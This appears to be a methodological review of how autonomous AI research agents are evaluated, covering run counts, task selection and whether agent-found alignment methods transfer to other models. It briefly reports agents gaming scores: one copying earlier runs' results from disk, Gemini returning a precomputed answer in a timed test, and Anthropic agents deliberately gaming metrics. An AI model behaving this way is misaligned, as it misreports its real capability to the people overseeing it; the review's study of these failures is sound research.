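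To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two systems at the 5% significance level, each system needs roughly 16 × (standard deviation / gap)² runs. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. The widest gap between two scaffolds on the same model was 0.0053, which would take about 66 runs of each to detect.

Smaller studies can suffice when the difference is large. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, all three runs of their system beat all nine runs of its rivals. If the systems were equally good, that would happen by chance once in 220 such comparisons. Many published differences are smaller. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) found a median reported margin of 3.4 percentage points across nine papers on methods that improve agents automatically. Detecting a gap of that size would take 5 to 23 runs per method, depending on the benchmark.

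The top-scoring run may also be invalid. Ten of the 312 flight-delay runs broke the task's data rules, for instance by training on the evaluation file, and those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs in the study. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka therefore rejected such runs before choosing the best.

The best result also needs a fresh test. In *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026), agents found a configuration with an error of 0.00066, but all ten later trainings of it had higher errors. This is the winner's curse, in which the best of many noisy results tends to overstate true performance. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a loop that guards against this by retraining the top few candidates with new random seeds. The loop accepts a candidate only if its average gain is at least twice the noise between seeds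 and every retrained version is safe.

### The intraclass correlation

Repeated runs on several tasks make it possible to ask how much of the variation in one agent's results comes from the tasks and how much from luck. The intraclass correlation is

σ²(between tasks) / [σ²(between tasks) + σ²(within a task)]

The intraclass correlation is 1 if an agent always gets the same result on the same task, and 0 if the task makes no difference and results vary only by chance. It is also the expected correlation between two runs over the same set of tasks.

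Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, had models answer questions from two benchmarks, mostly 64 times per question. The correlation between runs on the same question ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a test of general assistance, and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. The lowest value came from GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest questions, where about 70% of the variance was due to luck. On the same questions, GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.63 and answered 44.2% correctly, compared with 6.6% for GPT-4o. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is both more consistent and more capable.

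In their own figures, however, GPT-5's results on a given question varied more from run to run than GPT-4o's. The variance between questions was 0.019 for GPT-4o and 0.160 for GPT-5, which implies a variance within questions of about 0.043 and 0.094. GPT-5's correlation was higher because it solved some questions reliably and not others, while GPT-4o failed almost all of them. The correlation depends on the choice of tasks as much as on the agent, so a report should give both variances.

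The estimate also needs a fair number of runs. For GPT-4o on the hardest questions, it fell from 0.43 with two attempts per question to 0.30 with 64. An average of two attempts still contains a lot of luck, which the estimate includes in the differences between questions. The estimates stabilized after 8 to 16 attempts per question on the easier questions and about 32 on the hardest.

Answering questions is also a long way from research, so these values may not carry over to research agents.

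### What counts as one run

All these calculations assume that runs are independent, meaning that each starts afresh and learns nothing from the others. Agents that share findings are not independent, because one agent's lucky discovery or wrong turn soon affects the rest. A team of nine such agents therefore counts as one run, and the whole team is the unit of replication, which a researcher must repeat to measure how much results vary by chance.

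*AutoScientists* (2026) reports three runs on the nanochat training task, each with the whole team restarted from scratch. The teams made 75, 64 and 62 attempts at an improvement and pursued different ideas, but their final losses were close together, with a mean of 0.9784 and a standard deviation of 0.0010. Each run gives only one final loss, so the sample size for that standard deviation is three, even though the teams made 201 attempts in total.

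Counting agents instead of teams as the independent units understates the uncertainty. Suppose three teams of four agents produce 12 scores, and the intraclass correlation within a team is 0.8. The variance of the average is then 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.8 = 3.4 times what it would be for 12 independent scores. The 12 scores carry about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and a standard error that ignores the teams is too small by a factor of 1.8. With only one team, the variation between teams cannot be estimated.

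Runs meant to be independent can also share information by accident. While Garikaparthi and colleagues were setting up ResearchGym, an agent searched the disk, found folders from earlier runs and copied their results. The researchers isolated the workspaces before the final runs. *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026) lists every session on its scheduling problems, including failures, and notes that one of six Claude Opus 5 sessions on the same problem had received earlier code. Readers can therefore count five independent sessions instead of six.

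### What more runs leave unknown

Independent runs still share their backend's tendencies. Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 runs on ResearchGym's continual-learning task, where a model must learn new things without forgetting old ones. The agents gave their methods different names, but every method added small trainable modules to the network and penalized changes to important parameters. A hundred more runs would give a precise estimate of how well such agents do on that task, but would not show how they do on other tasks or whether a different backend would try something else.

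## Whether success on one research task predicts success on others

ResearchGym's continual-learning task came with data, a scoring program and baseline methods to improve on. Many research problems come with none of these, so an agent that does well on this task may still do badly on those problems.

An automatic score lets an agent discard a bad edit without judging it. An agent that investigates why a training method works has no such score and must decide for itself whether its evidence is convincing. Feedback speed also matters. Autoresearch's five-minute experiments allow about a hundred attempts in a night, but four-hour experiments would allow only two, so persistence would matter much less and the quality of the first idea much more.

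Research tasks differ in how much published work an agent can borrow from. Many people have written about tuning small language models, for example, while a problem that nobody has worked on offers few techniques to copy. Tasks also differ in whether the hard part is writing the code or choosing what to try. When a GPU program is slow, the goal is obvious and the difficulty is in writing a faster version. In other tasks the code is routine, and the agent needs skill in choosing which experiments are worth running. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) isolates that skill by having a fixed agent do the coding.

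These features probably tend to occur together. An automatic score makes it easy for people to compete on a problem, and the competition produces published techniques. A study with one task therefore can't show which feature the agent's success depended on.

### Four families of tasks

In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 36 tasks from an existing collection called AutoLab. Fifteen tasks belong to the System Optimization family, ten to Puzzle & Challenge, seven to Model Development and four to CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. Each task has a working but deliberately poor starting program, an expert's solution, and a time limit of 2 to 12 hours. A program scores the agent's final version from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting program and the expert's solution. Each model ran three times per task in the same scaffold, Claude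 Code, for a total of 756 runs.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score overall, 0.739, and led in three of the four families. GLM-5.2 narrowly led in the fourth, puzzles, where all seven models were close. Testing on any single family except puzzles would therefore have produced the same winner. The order below first place is less certain, since GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were within 0.029 of one another overall.

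The size of the differences between models varied much more. The strongest and weakest models were 0.150 apart on puzzles and 0.403 apart on CUDA, so a researcher who tested only puzzles would think the choice of model mattered far less than a researcher who tested only CUDA would. Some of this contrast may be chance, because the CUDA averages cover only four tasks, and averages over fewer tasks spread out more even when the models are equally good.

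The problem is worse when a family contains a single task. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, has 1,080 episodes but only 24 base tasks, one per family. A low score in a family could mean that agents are bad at that kind of work, or just at that one task.

Li and colleagues also scored three parts of each run. "Solution framing" is high when the agent finds a good solution early. "Execution" measures how reliably the agent's changes run and give correct results. "Feedback control" measures whether the agent keeps its best version and recovers after a change that made things worse.

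Agents had different weaknesses in different task families. On CUDA tasks, they averaged 0.370 for framing and 0.850 for execution, the lowest of any family, but 0.924 for feedback control. In Model Development, which is probably the closest to autoresearch, execution was the highest of any family (0.985) and feedback control the lowest (0.743). Agents there had little trouble writing code that ran, but they often lost improvements they had already made.

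The models also made progress at different speeds, which suggests that rankings depend on how quickly a task gives feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 ended up with similar best scores, 0.667 and 0.680. But Gemini's first evaluated version already had 84% of its eventual best score (about 0.56), while GPT-5.5's had only 45% (about 0.31). On a task that allowed only one or two experiments, Gemini might score much higher, even though the two score about the same when there is time for many. The comparison is loose because Gemini compiled or built its code about seven times per evaluated version, while GPT-5.5 did so about once every two versions. Gemini's first version may therefore have come later and after more private testing.

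### What carries over from one task to the next

A better scaffold can also help on one kind of task but not another. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 revise the Claude Code scaffold over four rounds, based on LongCat-2.0's behavior on three randomly chosen System Optimization tasks. The revised scaffold told the agent to work out what the scoring program rewards, to try a larger change when the score stops rising, and to protect its best version.

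On those three tasks, the revisions raised LongCat's average score by 0.12. The gain was 0.06 on the remaining System Optimization tasks, and there was no clear gain on the other task families. Part of the drop from 0.12 to 0.06 is probably the winner's curse, because the larger gain was measured on the same tasks that guided the revisions. It is more surprising that the other families showed no clear gain, because the advice seems suited to almost any task. One possible reason is that LongCat already had the best feedback control of the seven models, so it had little to gain from advice about protecting its best version.

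In another experiment, each model wrote lessons from its best run on one task per family and then attempted other tasks from the same family, with and without those lessons. The average effect ranged from a loss of 0.017 for Gemini to a gain of 0.093 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's lessons stressed checking the constraints and undoing bad changes. Thirteen of its 57 runs without the lessons scored zero, compared with none of its runs with them.

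More specific tactics transferred badly. Claude Opus 4.7 spent six rounds storing results for reuse, a tactic from an earlier task, on a problem where almost every input was new and stored results were no help. Gemini carried over a way of cheating. It computed an answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed test, which raised its best score on that task by 0.620 without making the computation any faster. The scores alone would make this look like a large success for learning across tasks.

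### OpenAI's agents on OpenAI's own work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, estimates how often the company's agents succeed at work its researchers actually delegate, as opposed to benchmark tasks built for testing. Success means finishing the job without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main estimates.

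| Work | Period in 2026 | Estimated success | In March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August 1 to October 18 | 79% | |
| Writing code to run and serve trained models | August 1 to October 18 | 25% | |
| Tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | October | 46% | 23% |
| Tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | October | 35% | 13% |

Success rates for the two kinds of work differ by 54 percentage points over the same eleven weeks, within one company and presumably with much the same agents. A study that tested only one kind would give a very misleading picture of the other. Monitoring jobs may also be shorter, and shorter jobs succeed more often. But doubling job length from one band to the next lowers the success rate by only 11 points, so length would have to matter far more outside these bands to explain the whole difference.

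The rise since March is harder to interpret. As EconoTimes notes, OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. For example, if researchers delegated only the two kinds of work in the table, and the share of monitoring jobs went from one in five to two in five, average success would rise from 36% to 47% with no improvement in the agents. The agents may have improved between March and October, but the averages don't show by how much.

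The researchers' comments suggest that the agents were still weak at choosing a research direction. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), interviewees criticized the agents' research judgment and credited people with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra. They also said that Codex had helped generate key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so this weakness may be shrinking quickly.

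### 86 of 107, and none of 135

Two 2026 studies of many tasks reached nearly opposite results. ScientistTwo beat published results on 86 of 107 problems (80%). In *Into the Unknown*, none of 135 submissions met the experts' standard.

The gap is too large to be due to chance. If the problems are independent, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 72% to 87% for ScientistTwo and 0% to 2.7% for the submissions in *Into the Unknown*. Several submissions on the same problem would provide less information than the same number on different problems. But even if the 135 submissions provided only as much as 15 independent ones, the upper limit would be 22%, still far below 72%.

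The two studies differ in their tasks, systems and grading. Two settings for each would make eight combinations, and the studies cover only two. No analysis of the two totals can determine how much each factor contributed to the 80-point difference, and the factors may also interact. Other evidence gives some idea of how much each could matter.

The choice of grading criterion could greatly change how successful an agent appears. Li and colleagues took the best of three solutions for each model on each task, 252 in all, and checked whether any used a genuinely new approach. Only three did, about 1%, although these same solutions scored well on the automatic measure, with averages between 0.67 and 0.79 depending on the model.

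That 1% may be slightly too low, because people reviewed only the solutions that Claude Opus 4.8 had labeled novel. They could remove false positives but not find novel solutions that the model had missed. The experts in *Into the Unknown* may also have required something other than novelty. Still, the example shows that the same work can look strong by one standard and almost worthless by another.

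The choice of tasks could also account for much of the gap, as OpenAI's 54-point difference suggests. An agent can beat a published result only where one exists and there is an agreed way to compare results, which favors problems with a measurable goal and an existing literature. Published results also differ in how much effort went into them, ranging from the first result reported on a problem to results that have stood through years of competition.

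The evidence for a difference between systems is weaker. The strongest and weakest of the seven models in *Beyond Final Scores* differed by 0.237 in average score on the same tasks with the same scaffold. That gap is in scores rather than success rates, so it can't be converted directly into a share of the 80 points. A system built for research could also differ from an ordinary coding agent by more than these models differ from one another.

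Grading or task selection alone could therefore produce most of the gap, but these two studies don't show how much either contributed. An easy next step would be to have the same experts grade ScientistTwo's 86 successes. If they rejected nearly all of them, the two studies would hardly disagree, because agents would often beat a published number without producing work that meets the experts' standard. If they accepted most of them, the gap would have to come from the tasks or the systems. Running ScientistTwo on the problems from *Into the Unknown*, with the same experts as judges, would then help separate the effect of the tasks from that of the systems.

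### How tasks get into a study

ScientistTwo's 107 problems are a large sample for this field, but they represent only the population they were drawn from. Researchers tend to choose tasks that are cheap to run, that a program can score, and that leave room for an agent to improve. These preferences are reasonable, but each can change the result.

In *Beyond Final Scores*, differences between models were associated with task cost. The models differed least on puzzles, the cheapest task family on average, and most on CUDA tasks, the most expensive.

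Studies that need an automatic score can include only some kinds of research. In all 36 AutoLab tasks, the agent has to improve something that already works. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a set of 56 physics research tasks, labels each task with the activities it requires. Validation appears in 84% of the tasks, data analysis in 71% and planning in 41%, but optimization in only 21%. Physics is not AI research, and these tasks had their own selection process, but they suggest how much research a collection of only optimization problems might omit.

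Researchers also leave out tasks on which they expect no effect. Li and colleagues tested the written lessons on 19 of 32 available tasks, because at least one model had too little room to improve on the other 13. This makes the experiment more sensitive, but the average gain then applies only to tasks with room to improve. If the lessons made no difference on the other 13, DeepSeek's average gain would fall from 0.093 to 0.055 across all 32.

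AutoLab's starting programs are deliberately poor and an expert has already improved on them, so a better solution certainly exists. A researcher with a new problem usually doesn't know whether a better solution exists, and has to decide when to give up.

Preparing the files can make a task easier. *WorkWorlds* (2026) tested agents on eight workplace tasks, each set both in a simulated company that existed before anyone wrote the tasks and in a small environment that experts built around that task. Agents scored higher in the small environment on seven of the eight tasks. When they found the relevant evidence, they did about equally well in both, passing 84.2% of the checks in the full company and 82.7% in the small environment, so much of the added difficulty was in finding the evidence. The best agent also differed between the two settings on three of the eight tasks, though those comparisons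 rest on few observations. A research benchmark that supplies the right data in a tidy folder probably removes some of the same difficulty.

The effect of selection can be written as a formula. Let g be the gain on a task, such as a team's advantage over a lone agent, and let s be the probability that the task gets into a study. The average gain in the study is then expected to be

average of g over all tasks + Cov(s, g) / average of s

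The covariance, Cov(s, g), is positive if tasks with larger gains are more likely to be included in the study. Suppose that half of all research tasks can be scored automatically, and that teams gain 0.20 on those and nothing on the rest. The true average gain across all tasks is 0.10, but a study that uses only scorable tasks will find 0.20. The formula also gives 0.10 + 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.20.

The formula does not include the number of tasks. Adding tasks of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval around 0.20, and the interval would exclude the true average.

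### Scorable tasks may be the ones agents get

People who build these task sets can reasonably reply that companies will probably first delegate work they can check easily, because an agent that runs all night is most useful when a program can verify its results in the morning. If so, scorable tasks are close to the tasks agents will be given, and performance on other tasks matters little. In the invented example, if 90% of the tasks that people delegate have an automatic score, the average gain in use is 0.18, close to the study's 0.20.

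This reply seems sufficient for some purposes. A company that wants faster GPU code can learn more from the CUDA tasks than from a broad sample of scientific tasks. It only has to check that its own code resembles the benchmark code.

But people delegate a wider range of work than the reply assumes. OpenAI's researchers ask agents to write code for running and serving models, and the agents finish only a quarter of those jobs unaided. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares models' "time horizons" on benchmarks and on companies' internal work. A time horizon is the length of job, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. At 80% success, the horizon estimated from benchmarks was 33 times the one inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google.

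The exact ratios are uncertain because the benchmark horizons are estimated from a general index of model capability and the internal horizons depend on what researchers choose to delegate. But even a ratio a quarter as large would be a serious problem for anyone who used the benchmark to predict how agents perform at work.

The reply also gives less support to claims about how fast AI research as a whole will go. The Rundown AI reports that the evaluation group METR found Anthropic's models improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, but cautions that such gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals. A research project usually needs both kinds of work. If agents instantly did the half of a project that can be scored, and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would finish only twice as fast.

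## Whether a method discovered by an agent works on other data and models

A method that an agent finds on a clearly scored task may fail on other data or models. Anthropic tested this in April 2026 with methods that Claude agents had found for a problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The agents nearly solved the problem on the dataset they used, but their methods had mixed results on other data and models.

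### Weak teachers and strong students

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves, and some of their corrections will be wrong. Weak-to-strong supervision imitates this situation with two language models. A small model, the teacher, labels examples, sometimes incorrectly, and a larger model, the student, trains on those labels. The student already has a good deal of knowledge, so a good training method might let it outperform the teacher instead of copying the teacher's mistakes.

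Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measure success by the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that trains on the teacher's labels and reaches 70% recovers (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5 of the gap. A student that matches its teacher recovers 0, and one that does worse gets a negative value.

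The measure puts different datasets on one scale, but it magnifies noise when the gap is small. An error of one percentage point in the student's accuracy changes the result by 0.05 if the gap is 20 points, and by 0.25 if the gap is 4 points.

### Nine agents on one chat dataset

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, both from the open Qwen family. On their main dataset, a model must choose the better of two replies to a user. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap.

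Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They shared findings and code. To score a new method, an agent sent the student's answers to a server, which returned the fraction of the gap recovered. The number of submissions was unlimited. The agents' best method recovered 0.97 of the gap.

The agents found a method that worked very well on this dataset with these two models. The comparison does not show which group does better research with the same effort, because the agents had far more working hours than the two researchers and could invent methods instead of tuning old ones.

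### Mathematics, code and Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues tested two of the methods on new datasets, where the student had to judge whether a solution to a mathematics or coding problem was correct. They could tune settings such as the learning rate but not add or remove any part of a method. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The second method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code.

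The second method failed on code because it relies heavily on the student's answers before training, which were much weaker on code than on mathematics. Its gain on the chat data was real, but it depended on the student's untrained answers being good enough on that data. Anyone can check those answers on a new dataset before trying the method.

The production test used Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system and a different set of chat comparisons. The method had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the original experiment. In its first step, the untrained student chooses the better of two replies, under several prompts and with the replies shown in both orders. The method then estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each example, and combines the teacher's label with the student's preference to produce a corrected label. The student trains on the corrected labels, and the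 method then repeats the correction and training once.

On Sonnet 4, the best version gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues report that the untrained model's preferences on this data were too weak to correct the labels much. They suspect the way they elicited those preferences was at fault. They had asked the model for a single letter, A or B, without letting it reason first or measuring the probability it assigned to each reply.

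This explanation is plausible but untested. The model, the data and the training system all changed at once, so the result can't show which mattered. It also doesn't rule out an effect on Sonnet 4, since a small gain could be indistinguishable from noise. And if a better way of asking did make the method work, it would work on production models only after somebody had adapted it to them.

The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* put it more strongly, saying in its headline that the results "vanished in production". It described the tested method as the best one, and Anthropic also calls it the agents' most effective method. But according to the technical account, that method scored 0.78, well below the record of 0.97. The method that did best on mathematics and code was apparently never tested on Sonnet 4.

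Methods that people devise also transfer only partly to new settings. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for trusting its own confident answers. Across 22 language datasets, with the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this term raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students it did slightly worse than plain training, and on some datasets it didn't help. They also tested chess puzzles and preference data, and none of their methods worked in every setting. A fair test of agents' methods would therefore compare how much effectiveness they and people's methods lose on new data and models.

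A method can also work at looser accuracy targets than the one it was developed for but fail at stricter ones. *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026) describes an algorithm for fitting equations to data that the system found while aiming for an accuracy of 10⁻⁴. The algorithm beat every rival across problems of different sizes and numerical difficulty. It also worked when the target was looser, but it failed to reach a stricter target of 10⁻⁶.

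### What happens when agents reuse a test set

Each score an agent receives contains a little information about the particular examples in the test set, so an agent that keeps the best of many methods is subject to the winner's curse. Suppose 100 students each have a true accuracy of 70% and are scored on the same 1,000 examples. The standard error is about 1.4 points, so if their errors were independent, the best student's score would be about 3.6 points too high. With a gap of 20 points, that adds 0.18 to the fraction of the gap recovered. Students trained on the same data make many of the same mistakes, so the real inflation would be smaller.

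Because the agents could submit unlimited answers, Wen and colleagues describe their test set as essentially a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods. The figure of 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high, but even if it were inflated by 0.18, most of the lead over 0.23 would remain.

More searching can also make a result worse on new data. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), an agent running Kimi K3 looked for a formula to fit some data. After seven minutes it had one with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.961 on its development data and 0.593 on hidden data outside the development data's range. The agent kept improving its development score, but its final formula did worse on the hidden data than the seven-minute one.

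Test-set reuse often does less harm than one might fear. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, explain this with a known result from learning theory. Suppose the feedback from the test set can lead an agent to at most M different models, and the test set has n examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured error rate of every one of those models is within

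√( ln(2M/δ) / 2n )

of its true error rate. M appears only inside a logarithm, so the margin grows slowly even when M is huge.

Agents in the study learned only whether each new model beat the best so far, which limited the number of possible feedback histories. With 50 submissions, 5,000 test examples and 95% confidence overall, the margin of error is 2.4 percentage points for the first model. By the seventh improvement, there are about 14 million possible histories, but the margin only about doubles, to 4.7 points. On the study's eight datasets, agents with this one-bit feedback did at least as well as agents that saw the full score.

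Bertran and colleagues also tested whether an agent's success depended on details of the test set. One agent searched for a good model, another summarized its strategy in at most 32 tokens, and a fresh agent rebuilt the model from that summary and the training data. The rebuilt models largely matched the originals, so a short summary was enough to convey the useful part of each strategy. When the researchers instead gave agents the validation data and told them to maximize the score by any means, validation scores were more than 10% better than held-out scores at 38 of 102 checkpoints. This gap disappeared when a fresh agent rebuilt the models.

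The test has an important limit because the validation and held-out data came from the same source, and even a very short strategy can depend on a peculiarity of that source. In Wen and colleagues' mathematics data, for example, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. The five-word strategy "Choose the most common answer" ignores the teacher, yet it would work just as well on fresh examples from the same dataset.

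Wen and colleagues had not predicted this trick or the others the agents found, but each of their datasets had a second, out-of-distribution test split, and the tricks worked on those splits too. In mathematics, the ordinary problems came from a large collection and the second split came from AIME, an American school competition. In coding, the second split had harder problems.

The likely reason is that the splits changed the questions but not how the researchers had assembled the candidate answers. If the most common answer is correct for 80% of the problems in both splits, then always choosing it scores 80% in both. For code problems, one trick was to group programs by the language model that seemed to have written them, since some models' programs were correct more often. That difference between models can easily hold for hard problems as well as easy ones.

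An out-of-distribution split can expose a trick only if it changes what the trick depends on. A different dataset usually changes more. For example, an agent counted identical answers in mathematics, but it can't do this with code because two correct programs rarely look the same. Wen and colleagues recommend letting agents search on several datasets and then testing their methods on new ones. Agents in both of Anthropic's studies also sometimes gamed the score deliberately, and *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes similar behavior in another group's projects.

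### Do distinct starting directions help?

The April study also compared two teams. In one, each of the nine agents received a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. The agents in the other team were not assigned directions. They soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, but still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers had. Wen and colleagues conclude that distinct directions make the search much more efficient.

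The evidence for this is one team per condition on one dataset. Because the agents in a team shared their findings, each team counts as one run, so the 18 agents provide a comparison of only two runs. Even if directions made no difference, the team with directions would have finished ahead half the time. The study's confidence bands for the variety of ideas come from resampling agents within each team. They show how much the nine agents in each team differed, but give little information about how another team of nine would have done.

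Anthropic's follow-up in August made a similar comparison with more teams. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave some teams no human idea to start from, some one idea shared by all five agents, and some a different idea for each agent. Seven teams of each kind tried to make a small model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. The teams without human ideas scored highest on average, but the differences were within the uncertainty.

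Different ideas made the search more varied at first, with 1.9 bits of entropy out of a possible 3, compared with 1.5 for a shared idea. This advantage disappeared after about 20 methods, and all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits in the second half of the search.

The later study weakens the April finding but doesn't refute it, because it used a different model, a different problem and smaller teams, and its agents all read the same literature survey first. It also supplied specific ideas instead of vague directions. Wen and colleagues had already noticed during development that a pool of specific ideas written by Claude led to much worse results than vague directions. Vague directions might therefore still help, but an advantage seen in one pair of teams is weak evidence that they do.

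A smaller experiment in the August report shows how uncertain such comparisons are. Chen and colleagues removed parts of their system, such as the shared forum, and ran each version once. The versions closed between 17% and 29% of the gap on one problem, a smaller spread than the one between repeat runs of the same version.

### Ten alignment failures

The August study broadens much of what was narrow in the April one. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten kinds of bad behavior in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each kind, a team had up to 48 hours to find a way to retrain a small open model. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

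Every team had to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, so an agent gains little from doing well on two benchmarks and neglecting a third. If a method closes 0.90, 0.90 and 0.01 of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.60 but the geometric mean is 0.20.

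| Alignment failure | Gap closed during the search | What the withheld benchmark changed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% | Choices in text adventures | Qwen 4B, 2 times the size |
| Deception | 82% | A new incentive to deceive | Gemma 9B, 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | An agent that uses tools | Qwen 4B, 2 times |
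| Jailbreaks | 67% | An unseen type of jailbreak | Olmo 7B, 1.8 times |
| Social bias | 60% | Two-person scenes, new occupations | Phi 14B, 2 times |
| Privacy violation | 57% | A different regulation, the GDPR | Phi 14B, 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | 41% | Unseen games from the same collection | Phi 14B, 4.7 times |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries | Llama 8B, 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions | Phi 14B, 2 times |
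| Sycophancy | 26% | New questions, repeated pushback | Qwen 4B, 2 times |

The average is 59% and the standard deviation across failures is 22 points. A study of reward hacking alone would have found near-total success, while a study of sycophancy alone would have found a modest improvement. The spread also reflects changes in the target model and benchmarks from row to row, and most of the results come from one team. Anthropic reports that several searches on deception averaged 85%, close to the 82% in the table.

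For all ten failures, the method that scored highest during the search also beat the untrained model on a benchmark withheld from the agents. The gains held on larger models, and in four of the ten cases the larger model came from a different family. The methods also mostly reduced bad behavior in Petri, a tool in which one language model invents conversations to provoke another.

Some of these tests are less independent than others. For the tests on larger models and with Petri, Chen and colleagues took a few of the leading methods and chose the one that did best on the withheld benchmark. They then measured the gain on the larger model with the same benchmark, which could slightly favor the chosen method. They did not use Petri to choose the method, so the Petri results are a more independent test.

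The withheld benchmarks also had to involve the same mechanism as the ones the agents worked on. Lying under pressure and lying when told to are different problems, and Chen and colleagues did not expect one fix to work for both. Their results therefore support the claim that a fix for lying under pressure works in new situations of that kind, but not the claim that it makes a model honest in general.

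### Searching on one benchmark or several

Chen and colleagues also checked whether using several benchmarks mattered. A team that worked on just one prompt-injection benchmark closed 71% of the gap on it, but its method closed −12% and 2% on two benchmarks the team had not worked on. They conclude that searching on one benchmark does not lead to a generalizable method. But the same method closed 69% of the gap on the withheld benchmark, which involves an agent with tools. Testing only on the withheld benchmark would have suggested that the method transferred almost perfectly, and testing only on either of the other two that it didn't transfer at all.

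The evidence from jailbreaks is more consistent. Three teams of eight agents each worked on a different benchmark, and each team made progress on its own benchmark. On the benchmarks a team had not seen, the average change from the untrained model was at most 0.03 in either direction, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A method found by searching on a single benchmark can work on others. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, agents improved the scaffold of a web-search agent using only one benchmark, BrowseComp, and raised its accuracy there by 22 points. The improved scaffold also gained 6 and 8 points on two other benchmarks, though the 8-point gain is uncertain. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tested improvements to a research agent on four benchmarks that were not used to select them. The gains carried over, and some of the largest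 were in weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks. Scaffold improvements may transfer more easily than retraining recipes because advice such as checking one's work applies to many tasks, but these cases are too few to establish this.

Higher scores on the benchmarks used for the search may also stop predicting better behavior at some point. Chen and colleagues used Petri, where a lower score is safer, to audit methods from different parts of the ranking. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4, and the top-ranked method 5.7. On prompt injection, the mid-ranked method lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.5, and the top-ranked method lowered it to 2.1. They audited four methods for each of only two failures, so they can't tell whether the benefit levels off or just grows slowly.

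A method's side effects may also carry over to untested uses. The study rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability, but its check could miss a drop of as much as 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

### A production model again

The follow-up returned to a production model, but with a different kind of test. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. The agent tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

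In April, the researchers applied a method from a small model to a large one. This time, the agent searched on the large model from the start. The result suggests that agents can find useful training data for a production model, but it does not show whether methods from small models work on production models. The strongest evidence on that question comes from models with no more than 14 billion parameters.

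The 65% is also a score on the Petri audit that the agent was optimizing for, and no benchmark was withheld. The released model's training had many aims besides this audit, so the two figures don't show that 2,400 examples could replace that training. Chen and colleagues say the finding does not apply directly to overall alignment. They did not test whether any of their methods' gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

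### Methods from agents other than Claude

All the research agents in both Anthropic studies ran on Claude models, and so did the Petri auditor and judge in the main August tests. The studies can't show whether agents with another backend would find methods that transfer equally well.

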